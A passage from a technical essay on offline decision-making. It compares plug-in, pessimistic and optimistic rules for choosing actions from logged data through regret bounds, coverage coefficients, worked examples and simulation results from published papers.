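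| 0.70 | Plug-in, B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | Pessimistic, A | −0.047 | 0.468 | −0.321 | 0.10 |

When the intervals hold, the penalty makes the first part zero or negative, but it can raise the second to as much as 2b(a\*). Pessimism therefore replaces the risk of overestimating any action with some underestimation of the best one, which is a good tradeoff when the best action has many records.

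A large first part only partly explains the plug-in rule's failures, although Jin and colleagues treat it as the cause. In one of their examples, all the actions are equally good, so there is no regret however large the first part is, and the third part exactly cancels the other two.

The decomposition also extends to sequences of decisions. Jin and colleagues' algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates the reward plus the value of the next state, subtracts a penalty, limits the result to the range of possible values and selects the action with the highest result. If the penalties bound the estimation errors for every state, action and step, regret is at most twice the expected sum of the penalties along the path that the best policy would follow. Penalties elsewhere don't affect this bound, so the log can contain little data on states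 and actions that the best policy doesn't reach.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, reach a similar conclusion for any rule that maximises an estimate in place of the true value. They bound regret by the sum of two quantities:

- the smallest value, over all options, of the option's gap plus the amount by which its estimate is too low;
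- the largest amount by which any option's estimate is too high.

The first is small if the estimates don't understate at least one good option by much. The second is small only if no option is greatly overestimated, because overestimating a bad option can change the choice. Underestimating a bad option does no harm.

A selection rule can subtract a fraction w of each option's full error bound from its estimated value. In the resulting regret bound, the part that depends on the most uncertain option is multiplied by 1 − w, and the good option's error bound is multiplied by 1 + w. If A is best in the running example, the regret bound falls from 0.515 at w = 0 to 0.304 at w = 0.5 and 0.094 at w = 1.

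### What the plug-in rule needs when models limit its choices

The plug-in rule does not need all-policy coverage if the learner can rule out some actions in advance. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this for contextual bandits. The learner has a set of candidate reward models and fits one of them to the log. The greedy (plug-in) policy can take only actions that at least one candidate model ranks highest, so the log need not cover the others.

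Proposition B.1 in the paper compares this policy with a pessimistic one that uses the same fitted model. Both bounds depend on gamma, a limit on the typical (root-mean-square) error in the model's predictions. Lee and colleagues measure this error after removing each context's average, because an error that is the same for every action can't change the choice. They define the coverage coefficient of a policy as the average, over contexts, of 1 divided by the probability that the behaviour policy takes the same action. (Rashidinejad and colleagues use the worst context instead of the average.) The bounds are:

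- greedy policy: 2·gamma·sqrt(C_F − 1)
- pessimistic policy: 2·gamma·sqrt(C\* − 1)

C\* is the coefficient of the best policy. C_F is the corresponding average for a policy that, in each context, picks the least-logged action among those that at least one candidate model ranks highest.

The −1 appears because the centred errors average zero under the behaviour policy. If the behaviour policy takes an action with probability p, that action's error is at most sqrt(1/p − 1) times the typical error in that context. Pessimistic selection subtracts the corresponding amount, gamma·sqrt(C − 1), from the estimated value of each policy with coefficient C.

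Suppose there is one context, and the behaviour policy takes actions A and B 49.5% of the time each and action D 1%. If D is best under at least one candidate model, C_F is 100 and the greedy bound is about 19.9·gamma. If every candidate model ranks A or B highest, C_F is about 2.02 and the greedy bound falls to about 2.02·gamma. This equals the pessimistic bound, so the prior knowledge that D is not best makes the penalty unnecessary.

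The theory assumes that one of the candidate models ranks the actions correctly, so C\* is never greater than C_F, and the pessimistic bound is never larger than the greedy one. But the pessimistic policy is harder to use because, unlike the greedy policy, it requires the learner to know gamma and the behaviour policy's probabilities. The paper's synthetic experiment measured the regret of greedy policies only, so it doesn't show whether the smaller bound leads to better choices.

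### Do the intervals hold for every option?

For the proof to hold, the lower end of every interval must be correct, because the rule could choose any action, but the upper end must be correct only for the best action. The Hoeffding penalty grows slowly with the number of actions covered at once. With delta = 0.05, going from two actions to two million only about doubles it for a given count. If the intervals fail slightly, so that every error is at most b(a) + e, the same four lines give a regret of at most 2b(a\*) + 2e.

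A more serious worry is that the interval formula may not suit the data. The Hoeffding calculation treats an action's records as independent draws with the action's true mean. Jin and colleagues allow the experimenter to choose actions based on earlier results, but they still require each reward and next state to depend on the past only through the recorded state and action. Medical records can violate this requirement. If doctors gave a treatment mainly to patients who looked stronger, and nobody recorded how strong they looked, the treatment's average recorded outcome would be too high even with a million records. The penalty would be tiny with that many records, so the pessimistic rule would overestimate the treatment about as much as the plug-in rule.

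Even the random part of the error is hard to bound for neural networks. Buckman and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the only bound available for these models was the trivial one, the full range of possible values. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead estimates uncertainty with a bootstrapped ensemble of models. Its convergence theorem assumes that the resulting penalty bounds the error for every state, action and iteration at once. A penalty can work well in practice without satisfying this assumption, but the theorem then gives no guarantee.

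### What if the log covers no good policy?

C\* is large if the best action is rare in the log, and infinite if that action is absent. When C\* is large, the guarantee may be too loose to be of much use, as with the bound of 0.936 above. The usual reply is that the data are then inadequate for any rule. Jin and colleagues prove a lower bound for linear models that matches their algorithm's regret up to factors of the number of features and the length of the task. They conclude that the algorithm's policy is a "best effort" that no other can improve on.

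That conclusion holds only in the worst case. The lower bound means that no rule can do well in every problem with such poor coverage, but other rules can still beat the pessimistic one in a particular problem. In the running example with mu_B = 0.70, the plug-in rule improves on the pessimistic choice by 0.10. The pessimistic rule is still guaranteed to compare well with well-covered actions, but that guarantee's usefulness depends on how good those actions are.

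### What if the model class is wrong?

Averaging each action's rewards separately requires no model that could be wrong, but with many contexts the learner must assume something about how rewards vary between them. Jin and colleagues' main result assumes that expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. Their penalty is large when an action's features point in a direction that is rare in the log. If each action has its own feature, the penalty reduces to a constant divided by sqrt(n_a + 1). The penalty measures uncertainty in the fitted coefficients and shrinks with more data. It does not account for the error from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship, which more data does not reduce.

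Jiang and Xie point out that in sequential decision problems, a model class that contains the true value function is often insufficient for learning it, unlike in most of statistics. The theory then needs further assumptions about the class.

A learner could enlarge the penalty to allow for a wrong model, but would need to know how wrong the model might be. Lee and colleagues show that a safe allowance can be crude. If predictions and rewards both lie between −1 and 1, their worst-case allowance makes gamma at least 2.8 when the learner fits rewards directly. With one context, the pessimistic policy would then choose an action logged 40% of the time over one logged 60% of the time only if its predicted advantage were at least about 1.15.

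If the model misses only something that raises or lowers all rewards in a context equally, a better remedy is to fit the differences between rewards in the same context, which removes the error. Lee and colleagues' bound for this method has no misspecification term. An error that affects some actions more than others generally remains.

### Does a smaller bound mean a better choice?

Comparing upper bounds on regret doesn't show which rule has lower regret in a given problem. In the problem behind Proposition 1 with N = 500, the pessimistic bound is about 0.48, higher than the plug-in rule's actual regret of up to 0.3. Yet the pessimistic rule almost never makes a mistake there, because an action with a single record has a penalty of about 3.6. Its advantage is established by the proof that the plug-in rule fails and by the pessimistic bound going to zero as N grows.

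Another problem is that the pessimistic rule maximises the lowest value that the chosen action could have, which is not the same as minimising the maximum regret. In the running example, given the logged averages, A's true mean lies between 0.553 and 0.647 and B's between 0.232 and 1, if the intervals hold. The pessimistic rule chooses A, with a maximum regret of 1 − 0.553 = 0.447. The plug-in rule chooses B, with a slightly lower maximum regret of 0.647 − 0.232 = 0.415.

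Buckman and colleagues concede that the plug-in rule's bound is not tight in every environment, but they expect it to be nearly tight in most real tasks. They argue that most policies have very uncertain values, because there are far more policies than data, so the plug-in rule will probably choose a policy whose value it overestimates. Since good policies are rare, that policy will probably be bad.

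Their 2020 experiments mostly fit this account. They used four simplified Atari games and 500,000 logged transitions, and varied the behaviour policy from near-optimal to random. The plug-in method did well with exploratory data and poorly with data from a near-optimal policy. The pessimistic method matched a near-optimal behaviour policy and improved somewhat on more exploratory ones. The exception was Freeway, where the plug-in method was close to optimal at intermediate levels of randomness, while the pessimistic method barely improved on copying the behaviour policy. The pessimistic method used a crude penalty that applied to any departure from the logged behaviour, so a more accurate measure of uncertainty might have done better.

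## How good the well-sampled actions are

The pessimistic rule subtracts least from the actions that the behaviour policy took most often, so it favours them whether or not they were good. This helps when one of them is among the best available and hurts when the best action is rare in the log. With two actions, we can calculate both effects exactly.

### A common action and a rare one

Suppose rewards are normally distributed with a variance of 1, and the log holds 100 records of a common action and 4 of a rare one. The true means differ by 0.5. With alpha = −1, the pessimistic rule subtracts one standard error from each action's sample mean, which is 1/sqrt(100) = 0.1 for the common action and 1/sqrt(4) = 0.5 for the rare one.

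Let D be the common action's sample mean minus the rare action's. D is normally distributed with variance 1/100 + 1/4 = 0.26 and standard deviation 0.51. Its mean is 0.5 if the common action is better and −0.5 if it is worse. The plug-in rule chooses the common action when D is above 0. The pessimistic rule chooses it when D is above −0.4, because the rare action's penalty is 0.4 larger.

Write Phi(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Expected regret is the gap times the probability of a wrong choice:

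- plug-in rule, in both cases: 0.5·Phi(−0.5/0.51) = 0.5 × 0.163 = 0.082
- pessimistic rule, common action better: 0.5·Phi(−0.9/0.51) = 0.5 × 0.039 = 0.019
- pessimistic rule, common action worse: 0.5·Phi(−0.1/0.51) = 0.5 × 0.422 = 0.211

Pessimism saves about 0.06 if the common action is better and costs about 0.13 if it is worse. If p is the probability that the common action is better, pessimism has the lower average regret when

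0.019·p + 0.211·(1 − p) < 0.082,

which requires p to be above about 0.675.

An even chance that the common action is better is not enough to justify staying with it when the two rules disagree. They disagree only when D is between −0.4 and 0, where the rare action has the higher sample mean. This happens with probability 0.26 if the rare action is better and 0.12 if the common one is. A disagreement is therefore evidence for the rare action, by about two to one, and a learner needs a reason strong enough to outweigh that evidence to stay with the common action.

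The break-even probability depends on the gap:

| Gap | Plug-in regret | Pessimistic regret, common action better | Pessimistic regret, common action worse | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.042 | 0.016 | 0.072 | 0.536 |
| 0.5 | 0.082 | 0.019 | 0.211 | 0.675 |
| 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.003 | 0.120 | 0.812 |

With a larger gap, a disagreement is stronger evidence for the rare action, so the learner needs more confidence in the common one. But disagreements also become less frequent, and at a gap of 2 the pessimistic rule's regret is only about 0.002 even when the common action is worse. The rule does harm when a common action is worse than the best by roughly the difference between the penalties. If the common action is much worse than that, there is enough data on it for the rule to reject it.

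### Which actions each rule needs sampled

Xiao and colleagues derive regret bounds for any number of actions. They assume that the true means lie between 0 and 1 and that the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance 1. Let

w_a = sqrt(2·log(k/delta)/n_a),

which is the penalty in their pessimistic rule and the bonus in their optimistic rule. Each rule's expected regret is at most delta plus the smallest value, over all actions a, of the following:

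- plug-in (Corollary 2): gap of a + w_a + the largest w_j among actions j worse than a
- pessimistic (Corollary 3): gap of a + 2·w_a
- optimistic (Corollary 4): gap of a + 2 × the largest w_j among actions j worse than a

As in the previous section, the pessimistic rule needs plenty of data on only one good action. The optimistic rule needs plenty of data on every action worse than some good one. It needs no data on the good action itself, because an unsampled action gets a large bonus while well-sampled actions get small ones. The plug-in rule needs plenty of data on both a good action and every worse one. When its bound is small, the bounds for the other two rules are also small.

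These bounds show which data matter for the regret, but they don't estimate its size well. In the example with 100 and 4 records, all three bounds exceed 0.5 at delta = 0.05, whichever action is better, even though no rule could lose more than 0.5.

The plug-in rule does need its extra requirement, however. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (2022) constructs a problem with A actions in which the behaviour policy takes the best action half the time, yet the plug-in rule's expected regret stays above about 0.02 for every log of up to 2^A records. With 30 actions, that is about a billion records. The records can therefore far outnumber the actions, whereas the reverse is true in the problem behind Proposition 1 of Rashidinejad and colleagues. The plug-in rule can fail even with so many records if the logging frequency halves from each inferior action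 to the next. For any log size in this range, some action then has about one record and can look excellent by luck.

### Simulations with favourable and unfavourable logs

Xiao and colleagues checked these conditions on four problems with 100 actions. The actions' true mean rewards fall from 1 in steps of 0.01, and rewards are normal with variance 1. In two of the problems, the behaviour policy takes one action 30% of the time and the other 99 equally often. The frequent action is the best one in one problem and the tenth best in the other. The pessimistic rule had the lowest average regret over 500 runs in both problems. The tenth-best action's mean reward is only 0.09 below the best action's, so the pessimistic rule can do best even when the well-sampled action isn't optimal.

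In the other two problems, the behaviour policy rarely samples the good actions (only the best one in one problem, the top ten in the other) and samples the rest equally. The optimistic rule did best in both. When only the best action is rarely sampled, it makes up 0.01% of the log and every other action makes up about 1%, so its penalty is about ten times as large as any other action's. The plug-in rule did not do best in any of the four problems.

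A second experiment used two actions with counts of 10 and 5, and then 100 and 10, while the difference between their true means varied from −1 to 1. The pessimistic rule was best in half of the problems and the optimistic rule in the other half, because with two actions and normal rewards, reversing the sign of alpha has the same effect on regret as reversing which action is better. In the example with 100 and 4 records, an optimistic rule with alpha = 1 has a regret of 0.211 if the action with 100 records is better and 0.019 if it is worse.

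The plug-in rule is in the middle in both cases, so it never wins. But if the two cases are equally likely, its average regret is 0.082, compared with 0.115 for each of the others. The number of wins is therefore a poor guide to which rule is safest when we know nothing about the behaviour policy.

In the third experiment, Xiao and colleagues also counted the problems in which each rule had the lowest average regret. For each number of actions k, they generated 100 sets of true means, spread evenly between 1/4 and 3/4 with a little noise added. For each set, they drew up to 100 random subsets containing half or a quarter of the actions, and gave each action in the subset 100 records. The pessimistic rule's share of wins quickly approached 100% as k increased.

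### Choosing the well-sampled actions at random

Their Proposition 1 gives a theoretical counterpart to this result. Suppose m of the k actions have unlimited records and the others have one record each. The pessimistic rule's bound is then smaller than the other two rules' bounds unless the well-sampled actions are exactly the m worst. If every subset of size m is equally likely to be the well-sampled one, the probability of this exception is

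m!·(k − m)!/k!.

It is 1/2 when one of two actions is well sampled and 1/252 when five of ten are. Xiao and colleagues conclude that pessimism is the best of the three options in most problems unless k is small.

But the proposition compares only upper bounds. For example, three actions might have true means of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2 and normal rewards with variance 1, with unlimited records of only the middle action. Because the middle action is not the worst, pessimism does better by the proposition's criterion. With delta = 0.05, however, the pessimistic rule almost always chooses the middle action and has an expected regret of about 0.59, while the plug-in rule chooses the best action about 60% of the time and has an expected regret of about 0.27. The plug-in rule's bound is about 3.5, five times the largest possible loss, so it is too loose for the comparison to be useful in judging that rule's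 regret.

The simulations avoid this weakness because they measured actual regret, but they also assume that the well-sampled actions are a random subset. That assumption favors pessimism when there are many actions, even though it looks neutral. The best of m actions drawn at random from k has an average rank of (k + 1)/(m + 1), so if 50 of 100 actions are well sampled, the best of those 50 has an average rank of about 2. A random half of the 100 actions includes at least one of the top five about 97% of the time.

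Suppose a behaviour policy with poor judgement concentrates on ten of the 100 actions, all from the worse half. Under random selection, such a log would occur about once in 1,700 draws, but this policy produces one every time. Conversely, assuming random selection understates the case for pessimism if the people who made the logged decisions had good judgement. The proposition is informative about logs in which frequency is unrelated to quality, for example because items entered a catalogue in an arbitrary order.

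The comparison also depends on how much each rule loses when it does worse than the other. In a simulation in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, the greedy policy performed better on average than the pessimistic one across many problems drawn from a prior distribution.

### Competent operators

If experienced people chose the logged actions, the common ones are probably good. A natural standard is then the value of the behaviour policy itself. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, bound how far each rule can fall below it. For a single decision, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the pessimistic rule's expected shortfall is at most about

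(sum of sqrt(n_a) over all actions)/N,

where N is the size of the log. The optimistic rule's worst-case shortfall is about 1/sqrt(n_min), where n_min is the smallest count. With counts of 100 and 4, these are 0.115 and 0.5. With equal counts, they are the same. Sentenac and colleagues don't analyse the plug-in rule, but we can compare it directly in the two-action example.

| | Behaviour policy's regret | Pessimistic rule's regret | Plug-in rule's regret |
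|---|---|---|---|
| Common action better | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.082 |
| Common action worse | 0.481 | 0.211 | 0.082 |

When the operators are competent, the pessimistic rule does as well as they did, and the plug-in rule does worse than continuing their policy. When they are incompetent, both rules improve on their policy, but the plug-in rule improves on it more. A guarantee relative to the behaviour policy therefore ensures good performance only if that policy is good.

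A good behaviour policy can also tighten the pessimistic guarantee. *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right* (2023) studies a method similar to that of Strehl and colleagues. It divides each reward by the logging probability plus a small constant. Its regret bound is proportional to a coverage coefficient with each term multiplied by the expected reward. If the behaviour policy is "reasonably good", meaning that it puts more weight on better actions, this coefficient can be at most the ordinary coefficient times the best policy's value. For an advertisement system whose best policy earns clicks 2% of the time, that is a fiftyfold reduction.

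The paper's experiments used 20 behaviour policies, ranging from nearly random to almost always taking the action a fitted model ranked highest. The method worked well across this range for most settings of the constant. However, none of the policies favoured bad actions, and the comparison had no separate plug-in baseline.

*Oracle-Efficient Pessimism* (2023) simulates logs from four classification datasets, using both a "good" and a "bad" logging policy. Each action is a guess at the class, and a wrong guess incurs a loss. The good policy mostly takes the action that a rough model predicts will have the lowest loss, and the bad one mostly takes the action predicted to have the highest. Both sometimes act at random. The penalty on a candidate policy is the average of 1/p, where p is the logging policy's probability of taking the action the candidate would take.

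The penalised method beat the same method without a penalty in 99.5% of the conditions, with a median reduction in cost of 11.7%. A quarter of the conditions used the bad logging policy, so the penalised method lost in at most about 2% of those. Several features of the design protect the pessimistic method, which is why this result seems to contradict the two-action example. The learner tunes the size of the penalty on half the data and can set it to zero. The actions the bad policy takes most often are also clearly bad, and thousands of logged records show this. The bad policy takes all the other actions only through random exploration, so it takes them about equally often and the penalty hardly affects the choice between them.

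The paper advises practitioners to always use pessimism. Its results support that advice when the penalty is tuned and the log includes some random exploration. They are less relevant when the penalty is fixed, or when mediocre actions are common in the log and the best one is nearly absent.

### Deliberate randomisation

Choosing actions at random weakens the link between an action's frequency and its quality. If the behaviour policy chooses uniformly, the counts are nearly equal and the two rules nearly always agree. Partial randomisation limits how small the rare actions' counts can get. Suppose a website picks between two layouts at random on 10% of visits and shows its preferred layout on the rest. In 10,000 visits, the less favoured layout gets about 500 records. With a variance of 1 and alpha = −1, the penalties then differ by only about 0.03, so pessimism can neither help nor hurt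 much.

The tables in *Oracle-Efficient Pessimism* allow a direct check. The one below gives the cost (times 100) of policies learned by linear regression from the smallest logs, which have about 7,000 records. The good logging policy acts at random either 10% or 1% of the time.

| Dataset | 10% random: with penalty | 10% random: without | 1% random: with penalty | 1% random: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
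| Letter | 32.0 | 46.2 | 33.8 | 46.1 |
| PenDigits | 23.6 | 32.5 | 21.0 | 40.7 |
| SatImage | 21.3 | 26.7 | 25.6 | 44.4 |
| JPVowel | 11.2 | 30.4 | 16.6 | 41.3 |

The penalty reduces cost in every row. On three of the datasets, it helps considerably more when there is less randomisation. On SatImage, for example, the reduction grows from 5.4 to 18.8. But on Letter, it falls slightly, from 14.2 to 12.3. The penalty helps less when there is more data. With 100 times as many records and 10% randomisation, the reductions range from 1.1 to 4.7.

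Work on recommendation systems fits the same pattern. In a wide range of simulations, Jeunen and Goethals (2022), in *Pessimistic decision-making for recommender systems*, found that pessimism helped most when the logging policy randomised little, training samples were few and actions were many. Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2022), in *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank*, explain that these logs are uneven because the system collects more data on the items it already recommends. Their pessimistic ranking method outperformed alternatives that ignore uncertainty. *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (2025) reports that a pessimistic method performed especially well when the logging policy rarely took the actions that good policies need. Most of this evidence comes from simulated behaviour policies, so it shows how pessimism's performance depends on the behaviour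 policy's competence and randomisation, but not how competent real operators are.

Someone who can design the log can randomise uniformly, which makes the penalty unnecessary. Alternatively, *Policy learning "without" overlap* (2022) suggests using outside data to guess which actions are best and taking those more often, so that a later pessimistic learner can benefit. In the two-action example, uniform randomisation is better even if the guess is right. With 52 records of each action, both rules have an expected regret of about 0.003. With 100 records of the better action and 4 of the other, the pessimistic rule has an expected regret of 0.019. Guessing is more promising when there are so many actions that uniform sampling would give each one only a few records.

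### Logs from adaptive algorithms

Many logs come from adaptive algorithms, which favor the actions that have done well so far. *Policy learning "without" overlap* proves that pessimistic learning still works with such data, and that the difficulty depends on how often the algorithm samples the best policy's actions. A good adaptive algorithm samples those actions very often.

One standard example is UCB1, an optimistic online rule. At decision t it takes the action with the highest value of m_a + sqrt(2·log(t)/n_a). *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (Wang, Chen and Lu, 2026) approximates UCB1's counts by finding the values of n_a that make these scores equal when the true means replace the sample means. With two actions, a gap of 0.5 and 10,000 decisions, the approximation gives about 62 records of the inferior action and more than 9,900 of the better one. The common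 action is almost certainly the better one, which is the ideal case for pessimism. But the plug-in rule will almost never choose the inferior action either, because that action's standard error is only about 0.13, a quarter of the gap. UCB1 takes an action less often only after collecting fairly good evidence against it, so a penalty has little to correct.

According to *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017), many standard algorithms for collecting such a log produce sample means that are too low on average, or at best correct. An action that does badly by chance early on gets fewer further trials, so its low average persists, while one that does well by chance gets more trials, and its average falls back towards the truth.

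Using a leading-order formula, Wang and colleagues estimate that, with a reward variance of 1 and 10,000 decisions under UCB1, the average error of an inferior action's sample mean is about −0.23 standard errors. The average error is about −0.12 standard errors for each of two equally good best actions and close to zero for a single best action. This bias acts as a mild penalty on the less-sampled action, so the plug-in rule is already slightly pessimistic with this kind of data. By comparison, alpha = −1 subtracts a full standard error when the variance is 1.

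This result concerns an action and a stopping time fixed in advance. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) proves that the net bias can be positive if the algorithm uses the data to decide when to stop and the analyst then uses them to pick an action. An offline learner always picks its action from the data, so the negative bias doesn't rule out an overestimate of that action's value.

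The pessimistic rule can do worse than the plug-in rule when the data come from an algorithm that commits too early. Suppose the algorithm tries each of two actions four times, then takes the one with the higher average for another 96 decisions. The final counts are 100 and 4, as in the first example. If the gap is 0.5, the common action is the better one 76% of the time, well above the break-even probability of 67.5%. Yet the pessimistic rule with alpha = −1 has an expected regret of about 0.10, compared with about 0.08 for the plug-in rule.

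The threshold fails here because it is based on the assumption that the reason for the unequal counts lies outside the log. Doctors may favour a treatment because of patients they saw years earlier, in which case their preference adds information to the recorded outcomes. This algorithm's preference was based only on the first eight rewards, which are already in the log. A learner that treats this preference as further evidence for the common action counts those rewards twice.

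## Worst-case and case-by-case comparisons of the rules

A log often lacks the facts needed to tell whether its common actions are good. A learner without those facts can choose a rule with a guarantee that holds whatever the true values are. The usual guarantee concerns worst-case regret, the largest expected regret that a rule has on any problem in a stated class. A rule is worst-case optimal (minimax) if no other rule has lower worst-case regret. How the rules rank by worst-case regret depends heavily on which problems are in the class.

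### The worst case with fixed counts

Xiao and colleagues fix the counts and allow any true means between 0 and 1, so any action may be the best one, including the one with the smallest count, n_min. Their Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on the worst-case regret of every rule, and their Theorem 2 shows that a wide range of rules come close to it.

The lower limit comes from the same kind of two-action example as the earlier lower bound for a given C\*. One action has a known mean of 1/2. The other has n_min records and a mean that is equally likely to be 1/2 + d or 1/2 − d. If rewards are normal with variance 1, the learner can do no better than to choose the second action when its sample mean is above 1/2. This is wrong with probability Phi(−d·sqrt(n_min)), so the average regret is

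d·Phi(−d·sqrt(n_min)).

The average reaches its maximum of about 0.17/sqrt(n_min) when d is about 0.75/sqrt(n_min). Every rule has at least this much regret in one of the two cases, however many records of other actions the log contains. If many actions have similarly small counts, this lower bound rises by a logarithmic factor.

For the upper limit on regret, let w be sqrt(2·log(k/delta)/n_min). With probability at least 1 − delta, every sample mean is within w of the true mean. If a rule adjusts each action's sample mean by at most sqrt(2·log(k/delta)/n_a), every score is then within 2w of the true mean. The rule chooses the action with the highest score, so its regret is at most 4w.

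The direction of the adjustment doesn't affect this argument, so the pessimistic, plug-in and optimistic rules all have a worst-case regret of order 1/sqrt(n_min), up to logarithmic factors. No rule can improve on that order.

The factors this comparison ignores can be large. On the earlier log of 100 records of a common action and 4 of a rare one, the plug-in rule's worst-case regret is 0.087. The pessimistic rule's is 0.21 with alpha = −1, and 0.58 with the full confidence penalty at delta = 0.05 (an alpha of about −2.7). A lemma in Xiao and colleagues' proof of their Theorem 4 implies that no rule has a lower worst-case regret than the plug-in rule on this log.

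In economic research on treatment choice, Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, notes that the plug-in rule is close to the rule that minimises worst-case regret when a trial gives each treatment to similar numbers of people. The problem is harder when the numbers are unequal. Guggenberger and Huang (2025), in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*, explain that exact solutions exist for very few problems. They approximate the best rule by simulating a game in which a policymaker and an adversarial nature take turns responding to each other's past choices. For treatments that either succeed or fail, the resulting rules can have substantially lower worst-case regret than the plug-in rule. The plug-in rule is therefore not optimal for every kind of outcome, although it is exactly optimal with two normally distributed rewards.

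### Why the plug-in rule can be both optimal and a failure

Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that the plug-in rule can fail badly even when the best action makes up 10/11 of the log, while the pessimistic rule succeeds. Sentenac and colleagues point out that this result is consistent with Theorem 2 despite the apparent conflict, because Rashidinejad and colleagues fix the coverage coefficient C\* when they take the worst case, and Xiao and colleagues do not.

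An upper limit on C\* excludes every problem in which the best action is rare in the log, and those are the problems where the pessimistic rule does worst. The table illustrates this for the log with 100 and 4 records. It gives each rule's largest expected regret over all gaps, with alpha = −1 for the pessimistic rule and alpha = 1 for the optimistic one.

| Rule | Common action is best | Rare action is best | Either may be best |
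|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Pessimistic | 0.026 | 0.212 | 0.212 |
| Optimistic | 0.212 | 0.026 | 0.212 |

Xiao and colleagues' class corresponds to the last column. If C\* can be at most 2, only the first column remains, and the pessimistic rule is clearly the best of the three. Chen and colleagues write that the pessimistic rule works in their own example partly because it "trusts" the preference in the offline data. Limiting C\* amounts to assuming that the problem is one where this trust is justified.

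The number of actions also matters. With one rare action, the plug-in rule's regret in the first column is still modest. Rashidinejad and colleagues make the regret much larger by adding so many rare actions that one of them is almost certain to look good by luck.

Their logs contain actions with a single record, which makes a fixed-count guarantee nearly useless. With n_min = 1 and d = 1/2, the two-action argument gives a regret of at least 0.15 for every rule, even with a million records of the other action. The upper limit in Theorem 2 is also uninformative here, because with two actions it falls below 1, the largest possible regret, only when each action has more than about 200 records. The rules are all "optimal" for a log with a single record of some action only because no rule can guarantee low regret on such a log.

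### Two mirrored problems

A more detailed standard compares the rules problem by problem. We could call a rule optimal by this standard if its regret on every problem were within a constant factor of the lowest regret that any reasonable rule achieves there. The comparison has to exclude rules such as "always choose action 1", which has no regret whenever action 1 is best. Xiao and colleagues therefore consider only rules whose worst-case regret is within a factor c of the lowest possible.

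Theorem 4 shows that no offline rule meets this standard if c is large enough to admit rules that lean somewhat towards one action. In online learning, by contrast, some rules meet a similar standard as the number of decisions grows.

The proof uses two problems with two actions and normal rewards of variance 1. For some positive number h, the true means are:

- first problem: 1/2 + h/n_1 for action 1 and 1/2 − h/n_2 for action 2
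- second problem: 1/2 − h/n_1 for action 1 and 1/2 + h/n_2 for action 2

Action 1 is best in the first problem and action 2 is best in the second, by the same gap. A log with sample means m_1 and m_2 is exp(2h·(m_1 − m_2)) times as likely under the first problem as under the second. The difference between the sample means is therefore the learner's only evidence about which problem it faces.

A threshold rule chooses action 1 when m_1 − m_2 is at least some threshold t. The plug-in rule has t = 0. A negative t makes the rule choose action 1 more often, which lowers regret in the first problem and raises it in the second. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result about choosing between two hypotheses, no other kind of rule can have lower regret than a threshold rule on both problems. The plug-in rule has the same regret on both, so no rule can have a lower worst-case regret across the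 two problems.

However, on each problem, a rule that favors the better policy does better than the plug-in rule. Such a rule also counts as reasonable if its threshold is at most a modest multiple of 1/sqrt(n_min). No single rule can favor the better policy on both problems, because it must make the same choice from the same log, whichever problem produced it.

With 100 records of each action and thresholds of 0.1 in either direction, the leaning rules have a worst-case regret about 2.3 times the plug-in rule's.

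| Gap | Regret when leaning towards the best action | Plug-in regret | Regret when leaning away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.048 |
| 1.0 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 8 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that any rule that does well on one problem has "arbitrarily larger regret" than the best rule on another. This is true of the ratio of regrets, which grows exponentially with sqrt(n_min) in their construction. But the largest ratios in the proof come from easy problems, like the one in the second row, where reasonable rules almost never make a mistake. The absolute difference in regret between two reasonable rules is at most of order 1/sqrt(n_min). Theorem 4 is therefore a good reason not to expect one rule to be best on every problem, but the choice of rule greatly affects regret only when some action has few records.

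Less is known about sequences of decisions. According to *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), the existing problem-by-problem guarantees mostly concern data that often include good actions. The paper leaves open whether an optimistic approach could improve on these guarantees when good actions are rare.

### Dividing regret by the difficulty of the problem

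Since neither standard separates the rules, Xiao and colleagues propose another. They divide a rule's regret on each problem by the problem's difficulty, and take the largest ratio over all problems. They define difficulty as the error of a good estimator of the best action's value when the best action is known. The obvious estimator is that action's sample mean, whose error is typically about 1/sqrt(n_a\*), where n_a\* is the number of times that action appears in the data. They prove that the difficulty is always of this order.

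The pessimistic rule's ratio is at most of order sqrt(log N) for a fixed number of actions, where N is the size of the logged dataset (Proposition 2). This follows almost directly from the rule's regret bound, which is about twice the best action's penalty.

Proposition 3 states that the ratio has no such limit for the plug-in and optimistic rules. In the proof, the inferior action has one record and is worse by 0.1. The plug-in rule chooses it at least 46% of the time, so the rule's regret is at least 0.046 however many records the best action has. The difficulty keeps shrinking as the best action gets more records, so the ratio grows without limit.

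A log with 10,000 records of one action and 1 of the other illustrates the effect of the weighting. The difficulty is about 0.01 if the action with 10,000 records is best and about 1 if the other is. The table gives the largest regret over all gaps up to 1, for normal rewards with variance 1 and the penalty that Xiao and colleagues use in their proof.

| Rule | Common action best: regret | Divided by 0.01 | Rare action best: regret | Divided by 1 |
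|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.17 | 17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Pessimistic | 0.00007 | 0.007 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

By ordinary worst-case regret, the plug-in rule wins by 0.17 to 0.99. After the weighting, the pessimistic rule wins by 0.99 to 17.

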